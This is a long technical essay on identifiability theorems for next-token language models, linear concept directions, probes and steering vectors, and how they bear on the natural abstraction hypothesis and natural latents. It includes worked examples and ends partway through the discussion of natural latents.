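# Identifiable linear structure in language models as evidence for natural abstractions

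## The claim, the argument for it and the terms it uses

Language models represent words and passages of text as vectors, which are lists of numbers, and these vectors show regular geometric patterns. For example, the difference between a model's vectors for "easy" and "easiest" is nearly parallel to the difference between its vectors for "lucky" and "luckiest". *All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2024) starts from this example because it is not obvious why researchers keep finding such patterns in different language models, since two models can produce exactly the same output from differently arranged vectors.

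Some researchers in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend, take the recurring patterns as evidence for the natural abstraction hypothesis. The hypothesis is that a wide range of learners in the same world converge on the same high-level concepts. Sceptics think the patterns come instead from word statistics, the way software splits text into pieces, or the habits of human language.

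### How a language model turns text into probabilities

The models discussed here are next-token predictors. A token is a unit of text from a fixed list, usually a word or a piece of a word. Given the text so far, a next-token predictor assigns a probability to every token on the list. LLaMA-2, which Meta released in 2023, has a list of about 32,000 tokens. To write, the software picks a token according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats.

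Two sets of vectors produce the probabilities. From the preceding text, or context, x, the model computes a single vector f(x), the embedding. For each token y on its list it stores another vector g(y), the unembedding. Multiplying the two coordinate by coordinate and adding up the products gives their dot product, f(x)·g(y), which is the token's score. The model turns scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

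p(y | x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / Σ exp(f(x)·g(y′)), with the sum running over all tokens y′.

If the list held only three tokens, with scores of 3, 1 and 0, the exponentials would be about 20.1, 2.7 and 1, and the probabilities roughly 84%, 11% and 4%.

(The word "embedding" also has an older use. A static word embedding, such as word2vec or GloVe, is one fixed vector per word, learned from which words occur together. Parallel differences became famous there, through work by Tomas Mikolov and co-workers in 2013. An embedding f(x) is a different thing, since it depends on the whole context.)

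The formula explains what the parallel lines amount to. Divide the probability of one token by that of another and the sum in the denominator cancels. Taking the logarithm leaves

log [ p(easiest | x) / p(easy | x) ] = f(x)·( g(easiest) − g(easy) ).

So the difference between two tokens' unembeddings determines how strongly the model favours one over the other in every context. Suppose the difference between the unembeddings of "easiest" and "easy" equals the difference between those of "luckiest" and "lucky". Then any context that makes "easiest" ten times as probable as "easy" also makes "luckiest" ten times as probable as "lucky", even if all four words are unlikely there. If the differences are parallel but have unequal lengths, the logs of the two probability ratios are proportional. Marconato and colleagues also prove the converse, that if the log ratios are proportional in every context,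 the differences are parallel, ignoring any parts of the vectors that never affect the output.

The geometry is therefore another way of writing down a regularity in the model's probabilities, and the mathematics places no condition on what the tokens mean. The same paper notes that the difference between the vectors for two nonsense strings, such as "1fv0sywi" and "eq2op3te", could be parallel to the difference for another nonsense pair. But the parallels people actually find involve words with related meanings or forms, which needs explaining. The paper suggests that these cases probably reflect "regularities in human-produced text". This leaves the main question open, since human text is regular partly because of the world it describes and partly because of grammar, and the relation between "easy" and "easiest" looks a lot like grammar.

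### Concept directions, linear probes and steering vectors

A concept direction is a direction in a model's vector space along which some nameable property varies. In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) treat a concept as any factor that can change in isolation, such as whether a text is in English or French, or whether the person in it is male or female. For each concept, they collect pairs of words that differ only in that factor, such as "man" and "woman" or "king" and "queen". If the difference between the two words' unembedding vectors points the same way for every pair, that shared direction represents the concept. The direction's length is arbitrary, but reversing its sign turns male-to-female into female-to-male.

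Park and colleagues' definition also depends on whether two concepts can vary independently. English/French and male/female can, because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations, but English/French and English/Russian cannot. They found directions for a variety of concepts in the seven-billion-parameter version of LLaMA-2.

Researchers use two tools to work with such directions. The first is a linear probe, a linear function fitted to read a property off a model's internal vectors. To build a probe for whether a text is in English, a researcher runs labelled texts through the model, records the vector h that each produces, and fits weights w and a constant b so that w·h + b is high for English and low for everything else. Success on new texts shows that the property is linearly readable at that point in the model, but not that the probe has isolated it. As Park and colleagues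 point out, if French text were disproportionately about men, a probe for French could also pick up maleness.

A steering vector is a vector that a researcher adds to a model's internal state, f(x), to change its output. Adding an English-to-French vector, for example, should change only the language of the output. Adding a vector v to f(x) changes the log odds of "queen" over "king" by v·(g(queen) − g(king)). To shift the output from male to female without changing concepts that can vary independently of male/female, a steering vector must therefore have a positive dot product with the male-to-female direction and a zero dot product with the directions of those other concepts. Park and colleagues prove that a vector meeting these conditions raises the odds of the female word over the male one and leaves the odds of French over English unchanged.

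These results concern the final layer, where the model combines f(x) with g(y). Experimenters often probe and steer a model's internal vectors at earlier layers, which the formula does not directly describe. A theorem about f(x) therefore does not automatically apply to a probe fitted halfway through the network.

### Three senses of "linear representation"

The linear representation hypothesis is the general idea that models represent concepts "linearly". Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, argue that the phrase covers a family of distinct claims. Three of these claims matter most here.

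- A constant offset: related items differ by about the same vector, so that h₂ − h₁ ≈ v for each pair. The "easy" and "lucky" example is of this sort, and steering vectors are offsets that a researcher puts to use.
- A linear readout: some weights w recover a property from the internal vector through w·h. This is what a successful probe establishes.
- An additive decomposition: the internal vector is a sum of feature directions, h = b + x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + …, where each Wᵢ is a direction and each xᵢ measures how far that feature is present. Methods that search a model for large numbers of features at once rely on this claim.

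An offset and a set of probe weights are easy to confuse because both are lists of numbers of the same length, but they transform differently when the model's internal coordinates change. Suppose an engineer multiplies the first coordinate of every internal vector by ten and adjusts the rest of the model so that its outputs stay the same. The first coordinate of every offset is then ten times as large, while a probe's first weight must be ten times smaller to give the same readings. In general, if an invertible matrix A transforms the internal vectors, offsets transform by A and probe weights by the inverse transpose of A. Whether a given probe and a given steering vector are "the same direction" is therefore undefined without a further choice of geometry, such as a rule for measuring angles.

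The confusion appears in well-known work. In 2024 Andy Arditi and co-workers reported that a single direction governs whether a chat model refuses a request. They added a vector to the model's internal state, an operation whose result depends on the vector's length. In a separate intervention, they removed the part of the state that lay along the vector, which depends only on the vector's direction. Both interventions worked, and Yao and colleagues accept both as valid. Their only objection is that the conclusion treats the vector and the direction as the same mathematical object.

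Linear structure can have more than one dimension. Some models represent the days of the week and the months of the year as points around a circle, which takes two dimensions.

### The natural abstraction hypothesis

Unlike the machinery described so far, the natural abstraction hypothesis concerns the world outside the text. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, developed it separately in a series of online essays. *Testing the natural abstraction hypothesis* (Wentworth, 2021) starts from the observation that most of the detail in a physical system has no predictable effect on anything far away from it. A gear contains a vast number of jostling atoms, but its effect on the rest of the gearbox can be summarised by one number, its angle of rotation. When balls bounce around a closed box without losing energy, chaos soon wipes out any usable information about where each one started, leaving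 only the total energy, the number of balls and the volume of the box. Wentworth uses "abstraction" to mean a short summary of the information that matters at a distance.

He splits the hypothesis into three claims.

- Abstractability: for most physical systems, the information that matters far away fits into a summary with far fewer dimensions than the system itself.
- Convergence: a wide variety of learners come to use approximately the same summaries.
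- Human-compatibility: these summaries are the concepts that people use in everyday thought and language.

Any one of these claims could be false while the others are true. For example, the world might offer good summaries, but learners with different aims might pick different ones. Machines might also learn nearly the same concepts as each other, but ones that no human has. Wentworth regards abstractability and human-compatibility as empirical matters, and hopes that theorems will provide much of the support for convergence. Wentworth has also argued, in a set of slides, that science would not work the way it does unless something like low-dimensional summaries were available fairly often.

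The evidence from language models bears on the three claims very unevenly. Matching directions in separate models are evidence about convergence. People can name the directions, which is evidence about human-compatibility, but the models' training on text written by people greatly weakens that evidence. Abstractability is a claim about physical systems, so the geometry of a language model hardly tests it.

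*Natural Abstractions* (Chan, Lang and Jenner, 2023), a long review of Wentworth's programme, divides the ideas differently. Its Universality Hypothesis is that many cognitive systems learn similar abstractions. Its Redundant Information Hypothesis is that natural abstractions are best described mathematically as functions of information that a system carries redundantly, in many of its parts. A person could accept either hypothesis without the other, though people sometimes treat them as one claim.

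The review then breaks universality down further, and one part that matters a good deal for language models is the claim that the set of natural abstractions is roughly discrete. A spinning gear has a rotational speed ω and a temperature T, and both look natural. One could also multiply any power of ω by any power of T, which gives an endless family of blends that no one has any use for. If learners could settle on any of these blends, they might track related information and still share no concepts. The same problem arises in vector spaces, where a blend of the male/female direction and the English/French direction is algebraically as good a direction as either one. The hypothesis therefore requires that the same few directions be special in both models, in addition to the models spanning matching spaces.

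Chan, Lang and Jenner also note that Wentworth's results describe which information a learner keeps but not how the learner encodes it. Two systems can hold identical information in forms so different that translating between them is impractical. The hypothesis as it stands therefore does not predict that models store natural abstractions linearly. Even if the world is full of such abstractions, models could store them nonlinearly, so linear storage would be a further fact about the models.

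Later work has concentrated on making the idea exact. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) defines a natural latent as a variable that satisfies two conditions, mediation and redundancy, and proves that it guarantees a form of translation between learners that make the same predictions. Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions*, an entry in a survey of AI safety research, estimates that the equivalent of one to ten full-time researchers work in this area.

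### Why alignment researchers care

People care about trees, cars and other people, not about the positions of particles. Anyone who wants an AI system to protect something, or to leave it alone, has to connect a human concept with something inside the system. Making that connection might be impossible. The philosopher W. V. Quine popularized the problem that two theories can make all the same observable predictions and still have entirely different internal structures. Similarly, an AI system could in principle predict the world very well using concepts that match no human ones.

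If the natural abstraction hypothesis is true, the outlook is much better, because capable systems will contain something close to the human concepts anyway and researchers will need to find them. Concept directions are attractive because a direction is about the simplest way a model could represent a concept. A probe could read the concept along that direction, and a steering vector could change it. *Convergence of abstractions*, a statement of one research group's aims, describes a more ambitious use. If a model contained an accurate enough representation of human values, engineers could build a fairly simple optimizer around the model and point the optimizer at that representation. The group calls this far from a sufficient plan for building safe superintelligence.

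In *Alignment By Default* (2020), Wentworth put the chance that ordinary progress in deep learning would produce aligned AI, with no special effort, at only about 10%. In his 2021 essay, he claims that the *inputs* to human values, meaning the things people care about, are natural abstractions. This is weaker than claiming that the values themselves are, because a system might have a very good concept of a person but a poor concept of what is good for a person.

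Chan, Lang and Jenner suggest that if the hypothesis is false, researchers might put more effort into making AI systems use human concepts, since there would be less reason to expect the systems to have those concepts already.

### The argument in five steps

Wentworth and Lorell think convergence is already, to a large extent, the normal outcome. Babies learn a new word from a handful of examples, so they must have most of the candidate meanings in place before they hear it. Neural networks contain a lot of structure that people can interpret. Engineers can often graft parts of one network onto another, or merge two networks, and get a working result. Concept directions in language models would add more precise evidence if the following argument holds. Its early steps concern only the models, and we can check them by proof or experiment. The step from the models to the world is an inference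 to the best explanation, so its strength depends on how weak the competing explanations are.

1. *Language models have concept directions.* Word pairs that differ in one property tend to differ by parallel vectors, probes read properties off internal states, and steering vectors change them. The objection is that these are separate findings about separate mathematical objects, and that some concepts need more than one dimension.

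2. *A model's output distribution fixes its directions.* The output distribution is the whole collection of probabilities that the model gives to next tokens, across all contexts. Training adjusts a model according to these probabilities and nothing else, so its internal arrangement might seem arbitrary, but identifiability theorems show that, under suitable conditions, two models with the same output distribution have representations that differ only by an invertible matrix. Critics reply that models from separate training runs do not have exactly the same output distribution, and often do not even have the same list of tokens.

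3. *Separately trained models share directions.* Researchers test this by carrying a direction from one model over to another, or by scoring how similar two models are overall; the related Platonic representation hypothesis, due to Minyoung Huh and co-authors (2024), is the claim that increasingly capable models converge on a shared statistical model of reality. Against this, sceptics say that similarity scores can come out high by chance.

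4. *The best explanation is structure in the world.* The models have different starting points and often different designs, and what they have in common is that their training text describes one world. But the text also has word statistics, a tokenizer (the program that cuts it into tokens) and human linguistic conventions behind it, and any of these might produce the same directions.

5. *So other learners will share them too.* This is the step that alignment researchers need, because it reaches beyond today's language models to future systems with other designs and other sources of data. The essay *Abstractions are not Natural* represents the opposing view, that which abstractions a learner forms depends on the learner as well as on the world.

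## What identifiability theorems prove about next-token predictors

The claim that a model's output distribution determines its concept directions rests on identifiability theory, a part of statistics. A parameter is identifiable if the distribution of the data determines its value. Suppose the price of a taxi ride is modeled as a × b × distance. Even unlimited data on rides can't distinguish a = 2 and b = 3 from a = 1 and b = 6, because both pairs give the same price for every distance. Only the product of a and b is identifiable.

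In many models, as in the taxi formula, the data determine some quantities but not others. Statisticians call a model identifiable "up to" an equivalence relation if any two sets of parameters that give the same distribution are equivalent under that relation. In the taxi formula, two sets of parameters are equivalent if they have the same product. For next-token predictors, the parameters are the embeddings f(x) and the unembeddings g(y), and the distribution is the output distribution. Under suitable conditions, any two predictors with the same output distribution are related by an invertible matrix.

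### Why equal probabilities force a linear relation

Geoffrey Roeder, Luke Metz and Durk Kingma proved the basic result in 2021, and Marconato and colleagues give a short proof under slightly weaker conditions. The result concerns two models, A and B, that have the same list of tokens, use vectors of the same dimension d, and give the same probability to every token after every context. A's embeddings and unembeddings are written f and g, and B's are written f′ and g′.

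The proof also needs a diversity condition on A. For any reference token y₀, let g₀(y) = g(y) − g(y₀). The condition is that A's embeddings over all contexts span the whole d-dimensional space, and that the differences g₀(y) over all tokens do too. The argument then takes four steps.

1. The log of the ratio between the probabilities of y and y₀ is f(x)·g₀(y) in A and f′(x)·g₀′(y) in B. The probabilities are equal, so f(x)·g₀(y) = f′(x)·g₀′(y) for every context and every token.
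2. By diversity, some d tokens have linearly independent differences g₀(y). Let these be the columns of a matrix G, and let G′ hold B's differences for the same tokens. Then Gᵀf(x) = G′ᵀf′(x). Since G is invertible, f(x) = M f′(x), where M = G⁻ᵀG′ᵀ. The context x does not appear in M, so one matrix works for all contexts.
3. Also by diversity, some d contexts have linearly independent embeddings in A. Those embeddings are M times B's embeddings, which is possible only if M is invertible.
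4. Substituting f′(x) = M⁻¹f(x) into the equation of step 1 gives f(x)·g₀(y) = f(x)·M⁻ᵀg₀′(y) for every context. Since the embeddings f(x) span the space, g₀(y) = M⁻ᵀg₀′(y).

So A and B are linearly equivalent. M converts B's embeddings into A's, and its inverse transpose does the same for the unembedding differences. The proof makes no assumption about how either model computes its vectors. The conclusion would hold even if A were a transformer, the design behind most current language models, and B were an impossibly large lookup table.

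Diversity requires at least d + 1 tokens. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, conclude that OpenAI's GPT-2 easily satisfies the condition because it has about 50,000 tokens and far fewer dimensions. But having enough tokens only makes diversity possible and doesn't guarantee it, because 50,000 vectors can still lie in a lower-dimensional subspace.

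Marconato and colleagues weaken the 2021 conditions in one way that matters for real models. Roeder, Metz and Kingma required the *differences* between embeddings to span the space, while the newer proof requires only that the embeddings themselves span it. Some models add a fixed amount to each token's score, whatever the context. To fit such a model into the formula, one coordinate of f(x) has to equal 1 in every context. The differences between embeddings are then always 0 in that coordinate, so they cannot span the space.

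### A worked example

Four tokens and two dimensions are enough to show what the theorem allows. Let B have the unembeddings in the table below. Its first coordinate separates the "lucky" words from the "easy" words, and its second separates superlatives from plain adjectives. In some context, B's embedding is f′ = (0.5, 2). Now build A from B with the matrix

M = [[1, 1], [0, 2]],

where each inner bracket is a row. A's embedding for the same context is M f′ = (0.5 + 2, 2 × 2) = (2.5, 4). The inverse transpose of M turns an unembedding (a, b) into (a, (b − a)/2).

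| Token | Unembedding in B | Unembedding in A | Score in both | Probability in both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| easy | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 | 4.5% |
| easiest | (0, 1) | (0, 0.5) | 2 | 33.3% |
| lucky | (1, 0) | (1, −0.5) | 0.5 | 7.4% |
| luckiest | (1, 1) | (1, 0) | 2.5 | 54.8% |

For instance, "lucky" scores 0.5 × 1 + 2 × 0 = 0.5 in B and 2.5 × 1 + 4 × (−0.5) = 0.5 in A. The scores also agree in every other context, because M and its inverse transpose cancel in each dot product.

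In B the four unembeddings are the corners of a square, and in A they are the corners of a slanted parallelogram. Opposite sides are parallel and equal in both shapes, so in each model "easiest" minus "easy" is the same vector as "luckiest" minus "lucky". But the vectors for "easiest" and "lucky" are at right angles in B, while in A their cosine is about −0.45, an angle of about 117 degrees. A researcher who measured only cosines would conclude that being superlative and being a "lucky" word are unrelated in B and opposed in A, although the two models behave identically on every input.

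The change matters for steering. Suppose a researcher uses the difference between "easiest" and "easy" as a steering vector. In B this means adding (0, 1) to the embedding, which raises the log odds of "easiest" over "easy" by 1 and doesn't change the log odds of "lucky" over "easy". In A it means adding (0, 0.5), which raises the log odds of "easiest" over "easy" by 0.25 but also lowers those of "lucky" over "easy" by 0.25. To get the same effect in A as in B, the researcher would have to add M times (0, 1), or (1, 2), which is not parallel to the difference between any two of A's unembeddings.

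### What the output distribution fixes and what it leaves open

When diversity holds, two models with the same output distribution can differ by any invertible matrix and by nothing else. A quantity is therefore identifiable exactly when no invertible matrix changes it.

| Quantity | Identifiable? | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Ratios between token probabilities | Yes | "easiest" is 7.4 times as probable as "easy" in both |
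| Parallelism of differences | Yes | Opposite sides stay parallel |
| Relative lengths of parallel differences | Yes | Opposite sides stay equal |
| What a linear readout can recover | Yes | Weights (0, 1) on B's embedding and (0, 0.5) on A's both give 2 |
| Angles and cosines | No | 90 degrees becomes about 117 |
| Lengths, and relative lengths in different directions | No | "easiest" and "lucky" both have length 1 in B, but 0.5 and 1.12 in A |
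| Preferred axes | No | "lucky" lies on the first axis in B and off it in A |

The same rule applies to shapes. If one model placed the days of the week evenly around a circle, an equivalent model could place them around a long, thin ellipse, where they would keep their cyclic order but lose their even spacing.

The last row of the table is relevant to the natural abstraction hypothesis, which requires the same few directions to be special in different learners. M maps every direction in B to a direction in A, including meaningless blends of two concepts. Linear equivalence therefore matches the two models' directions but gives no reason to prefer some directions to others. In the example, the superlative direction stands out because English has pairs of words that differ in that respect.

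Yao and colleagues generalize the point by sorting common measurements by which transformations leave them unchanged. An affine transformation multiplies all vectors by an invertible matrix and may also shift them. It preserves the dimensions of subspaces and how they contain or intersect one another. A similarity allows only rotations, reflections, shifts and uniform scaling, so it also preserves angles, cosines, nearest neighbours and the ranking of directions by how much the data vary along them. An isometry also excludes scaling, so it preserves lengths and distances as well. Models with the same output distribution are guaranteed to agree only on measurements that every invertible matrix preserves, which excludes most of the geometry researchers usually report.

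Their general rule is that if someone can rewrite a model's parameters without changing what the model computes, and the rewriting changes a measured quantity, then the quantity belongs to that set of parameters and not to the function the model computes. This applies deep inside current models as well as at the output. In a transformer's attention step, the model compares a "query" vector from one position in the text with "key" vectors from other positions, using dot products. Multiplying all the queries by an invertible matrix and all the keys by its inverse transpose leaves every dot product as it was, just as M did in the example, but it changes the cosines between keys. (The common ways of encoding word order restrict which matrices are allowed but do not remove the freedom.)

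Yao and colleagues apply this to KeyDiff, a 2025 method that saves memory by discarding stored keys according to their cosine similarity to one another. Two sets of parameters that compute the same function can lead KeyDiff to discard different tokens. Yao and colleagues object to using angles between keys to explain a computation that does not depend on those angles, though they do not question that KeyDiff works in practice.

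Training still produces one particular set of parameters, and its angles are facts about the model that an engineer actually has. Yao and colleagues accept this, but add that anyone drawing a wider conclusion must show that the angles stay the same across training runs. This seems right, and it makes recurring angles more interesting. If many separately trained models had the same angles between the same concepts, the output distribution could not explain the match, so something about training or architecture would have to.

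Researchers can also change the rule for measuring angles, as Park and colleagues do to make concepts that can vary independently perpendicular. In the example, replacing the ordinary dot product of two unembeddings u and v in A with uᵀMMᵀv restores the right angle between "easiest" and "lucky". But according to Yao and colleagues, Satvik Golechha and co-workers argue that nearly perpendicular directions are common in any high-dimensional space, and that the mathematical operation behind such a rule can itself produce them. Perpendicular concept directions found this way are therefore weak evidence that a model has separated the concepts.

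### Models with idle dimensions or different sizes

Without diversity, the linear relation can fail. Marconato and colleagues give an example with three tokens whose unembeddings are (1, 0), (1, 1) and (1, −1). The first coordinate of f(x) adds the same amount to all three scores, so it cancels when the model turns scores into probabilities. Adding a wave-shaped distortion to the first coordinate of every embedding therefore leaves the output unchanged, but no matrix relates the original embeddings to the distorted ones. A probe that read a property from the first coordinate of the original embeddings could fail completely on the distorted ones.

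The 2021 theorem also requires the two models' vectors to have the same dimension, but developers often choose different dimensions. Marconato and colleagues remove both requirements in their main theorem by considering only the parts of the vectors that affect the output. The embeddings span one space, and the unembedding differences span another. Projecting the second space onto the first gives a subspace, and only the part of f(x) in that subspace, written f*(x), affects any score. Projecting the first space onto the second gives another subspace, which contains the part of g₀(y) that matters, g*(y). The two subspaces always have the same dimension, which the paper calls the model's effective complexity.

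For example, suppose a model's vectors have three coordinates, its embeddings vary only in the first and second, and its unembedding differences vary only in the first and third. Only the first coordinate contributes to their dot products, because one of the two vectors is always zero in each of the others, so the effective complexity is 1.

Two models are *extended-linearly equivalent* if they have the same effective complexity and there are matrices M and N, invertible between the relevant subspaces, such that

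f*(x) = M f*′(x) and g*(y) = N g*′(y)

for every context and token, with M and N matched so that the dot products agree. Marconato and colleagues prove that two next-token predictors have the same output distribution if and only if they are extended-linearly equivalent, whatever their dimensions. Effective complexity is therefore a property of the distribution itself. If a model with 1,000 dimensions and one with 2,000 produce identical probabilities, they use the same number of dimensions to do it. The theorem places no restriction on what a model does with the remaining dimensions.

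### All or none

The theorem compares two models' vectors, whereas a concept direction is a pattern within one model. The two are easy to connect when the pattern consists of parallel differences between vectors. Parallel differences correspond to proportional log probability ratios, and two models with the same distribution have the same ratios. The same differences are therefore parallel in both models, within the part of the vectors that affects the output.

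For patterns among embeddings, Marconato and colleagues use an idea that Alberto Paccanaro and Geoffrey Hinton introduced in 2001, relational linearity. Take a context s, such as "All roads lead to Rome", and a query q, such as "What is the written language?". A model represents the query linearly if a single matrix R and a single vector r turn the embedding of any context into the embedding of that context followed by the query:

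f(s followed by q) = R f(s) + r.

The full definition requires this only for the part of the embedding that affects the tokens of interest, such as the names of languages. When the equation holds, the embedding of "All roads lead to Rome" contains the model's answer in linear form before anyone asks the question. Evan Hernandez and co-workers reported in 2024 that the hidden layers of language models have this property for some relations.

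If A represents a query linearly and f(x) = M f′(x), then

f′(s followed by q) = M⁻¹RM f′(s) + M⁻¹r,

so B represents it linearly too, with a different matrix. Marconato and colleagues prove the general version, in which the models may have idle dimensions. It needs the extra condition that the property involves only the parts of the vectors that affect the output. Given that condition, a relational linear property holds in all the models that share an output distribution or in none of them.

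It follows that if a model represents the query "Is the text written in English?" linearly, a linear probe on f(s) can give exactly the probability that the model would assign to "yes" rather than "no" if someone appended the question to s. The same probe, suitably transformed, works in every equivalent model. It recovers the model's own answer, which may be wrong. Under further conditions on the subspaces involved, the paper also derives steering vectors, such as one that changes the answer to "Is it in English?" without changing the answer to "Is it in Italian?".

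The theorem shows that either all models with the same output distribution represent a given query linearly or none do, but it does not show that any do. It could therefore explain why linear properties are so widespread, but not where they come from, which Marconato and colleagues leave to future work. Yibo Jiang and co-workers addressed that question in 2024 by making assumptions about hidden variables behind the text. Because the theorem applies whether or not a pattern means anything, equivalent models would also share parallels between nonsense strings, so identifiability alone cannot show that a pattern is a natural abstraction.

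Marconato and colleagues also ask why researchers keep finding parallelism in whole vectors when their theorem guarantees it only in the part that affects the output. Many published plots use principal component analysis, which projects the vectors onto the few directions in which they vary most. If the vectors had large, arbitrary components in the dimensions that don't affect the output, those components would dominate the plots and hide the parallel lines. The lines are visible, so those components must be small.

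They suggest two explanations. Developers may happen to choose dimensions for which diversity holds, in which case there are no idle dimensions and the older theorem covers everything. Or the training algorithm or architecture may favour tidy arrangements over others with identical output. If the second explanation is right, part of the regularity people observe comes from the learner rather than from the text or the world.

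### From the theorem to trained models

To apply the theorem to real models, we have to argue that separately trained models have the same output distribution. The argument would be that training rewards a model for giving high probability to the tokens that come next, and a model does this best when its probabilities match the data distribution exactly. If two models both reach that optimum, they have the same output distribution, so they are extended-linearly equivalent. Marconato and colleagues give several reasons why this might fail, and they also set aside the possibility that training gets stuck before reaching the optimum.

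- *Capacity.* A model with a fixed number of dimensions may be unable to express the data distribution, and there may be no number of dimensions that would suffice.
- *Impossible text.* The formula for probabilities uses exponentials, which are never zero, so every next-token predictor gives some probability to every string. Some strings never occur in the real distribution. A model can approach a probability of zero by making scores more and more negative, but it can never reach it, so there is no exact optimum for two models to share.
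- *Vocabulary.* The theorem covers only models with the same list of tokens. Marconato and colleagues conjecture that a version restricted to the shared tokens may hold.
- *All contexts.* The models have to agree after every possible string, including strings that no one has ever written.

The theorem also covers only the final layer, and Nielsen and colleagues describe the identifiability of earlier layers as an open problem.

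### When two distributions are close but not equal

Real models at best come close to the data distribution and to each other. Nielsen and colleagues show that nearly equal distributions imply nearly equivalent representations under some measures of closeness but not others.

The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For one context, it is the sum over all tokens y of

p(y | x) · log [ p(y | x) / p′(y | x) ],

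and for two models it is the average of this sum over contexts. It is zero only if the distributions are the same. It is also the natural measure here, because the standard training loss equals the KL divergence between the data and the model plus a constant. Nielsen and colleagues prove that however small a KL divergence one asks for, there are pairs of models that achieve it and whose embeddings are still far from linearly equivalent. The only requirement is that there are more tokens than dimensions.

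A difference between two models that barely affects the training loss can greatly change the geometry, because the KL divergence weights each log ratio by the probability of the token, while the identifiability proof uses the log ratios of improbable tokens just as much as those of probable ones. Suppose two models both give "mat" a probability of 99.89% after "the cat sat on the". One gives "rug" 0.1% and "comet" 0.01%, and the other swaps these two probabilities. The KL divergence between the models is only about 0.002, yet the first makes "rug" ten times as probable as "comet" and the second makes it a tenth as probable.

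The proof uses this principle to construct two models. In the first, each context's embedding points most nearly towards the unembedding of one token, which is the model's top prediction. The second model shuffles the unembeddings among the tokens and moves each context's embedding so that it points towards its own token's new position. Both models make the same top predictions, but tokens that are neighbours in one may be far apart in the other. Lengthening all the unembeddings by the same factor scales up every score without moving the embeddings. As the factor grows, the top token takes nearly all the probability in both models, and their disagreement about the other tokens contributes less and less to the KL divergence.

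Nielsen and colleagues simulated such a pair. They measured how similar the embeddings were using mean canonical correlation, which is 1 when one set is an invertible linear transformation of the other and 0 when the two have no linear relation.

| Length of unembeddings | KL divergence | Mean canonical correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.8866 | 0.0006 |
| 6 | 0.2230 | 0.0007 |
| 9 | 0.0369 | 0.0004 |
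| 12 | 0.0055 | 0.0006 |
| 15 | 0.0008 | 0.0008 |
| 18 | 0.0001 | 0.0010 |

If each input in the training data has only one correct output, two models can both get arbitrarily close to a perfect training loss and still have quite different representations.

The proof shows that bad pairs exist but doesn't show that training finds them. The construction needs both models to be almost certain of the next token in every context, and ordinary text is less predictable than that. After "she bought a", dozens of words are plausible, and a model with a low KL divergence from the data has to get the ratios among them roughly right. Directions that separate common, interchangeable words are therefore probably safer than directions that depend on words that are improbable almost everywhere. However, Nielsen and colleagues point out that language, too, often has only a few plausible next tokens.

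Their experiment with trained models is suggestive but does not quite test the theorem. They trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, with two-dimensional embeddings so that they could plot them. The cluster of trucks lay between automobiles and ships in one training run, and between automobiles and horses in another. The two classifiers had almost the same test loss, 1.19 and 1.18, but a mean canonical correlation of only 0.55. However, the KL divergence between them was about 1.1, larger than any in the table above. The experiment therefore shows that equally good models can have different representations, but not that models with nearly equal distributions can. Ten classes in two dimensions also have little room, which may make rearrangements more likely than with thousands of dimensions.

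Nielsen and colleagues define another distance between distributions, for which closeness does guarantee similarity. For each token, it takes the log probabilities from both models and rescales each model's by how much that model's log ratio between the token and a reference token varies across contexts. It then measures how much the difference between the two rescaled values varies across contexts. A matching calculation compares contexts across tokens. The distance is essentially the largest value from any of these calculations, so it doesn't give less weight to disagreements about improbable tokens. For the simulated pair, this distance stays at about 1.32 while the KL divergence falls to almost zero.

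If two models with d-dimensional vectors are at most ε apart, the dissimilarity of their representations is at most 2dε, on a scale from 0 (linear equivalence) to 1 (no linear relation). This bound is informative only if ε is below 1/(2d), which is 0.25 for two dimensions and 1/8,000 for 4,000 dimensions. Even the worst token on the list must meet that threshold. The CIFAR-10 classifiers were not close enough for the guarantee to apply even in two dimensions, and language models would have to meet a far stricter threshold. Nielsen and colleagues say that the bound is loose and expect that someone could tighten it.

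Some evidence suggests that larger networks do better than the worst case. Nielsen and colleagues trained small networks, 16 to 256 units wide, to sort points in a plane into classes, using twenty random starting points for each width. Among the networks that reached 90% accuracy, the wider ones had more similar representations, and their distributions were closer under the new distance. Roeder, Metz and Kingma had already reported that learned representations move towards linear equivalence as models and datasets grow. The theorems do not predict this trend, since they compare finished models and do not describe how training selects among them. Nielsen and colleagues note that representations often look similar even when the dataset, architecture and training method change, and they leave open why this happens.

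## Whether an identifiable direction is a natural latent

Linear equivalence doesn't distinguish between directions, so it can't show which ones represent natural abstractions. The theory of natural latents is an attempt to identify the variables that many learners should share. It concerns when one learner's concept must be a function of another's, and it doesn't involve vectors.

### Any mediator determines any redundant variable

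Wentworth and Lorell consider two agents, Alice and Bob, who each build a probabilistic model of the same two observables, X₁ and X₂, such as two chunks of a gas or two batches of coin flips. The agents give the same probability to every combination of values, but each explains the observations with its own hidden variables, called latent variables, and Alice's may be completely different from Bob's.

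A latent variable Λ *mediates* between X₁ and X₂ if they are independent once one knows Λ:

P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ).

Suppose a die has an unknown bias. Earlier rolls help predict later ones, but only because they reveal the bias. Someone who already knew the bias would learn nothing more about later rolls from the earlier ones.

A variable R is *redundant* over X₁ and X₂ if either observable alone determines R, so that R = r₁(X₁) = r₂(X₂) for some functions r₁ and r₂. The colour of a bicycle in a photograph is roughly redundant over small patches of the bicycle, because any patch shows the colour. A natural latent is redundant and also mediates between the observables. The standard example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium. Each chunk of gas reveals the temperature, and the detailed states of separate chunks are independent given the temperature.

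The central theorem is that any mediator determines any redundant variable. Given a value of the mediator Λ, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so r₁(X₁) and r₂(X₂) are independent too. But they are always equal, because both are R. Two independent variables can always be equal only if each has a single possible value. For example, if R could still be 0 or 1 with equal probability, r₁(X₁) and r₂(X₂) would disagree half the time. R therefore has only one possible value for each value of Λ, so it is a function of Λ.

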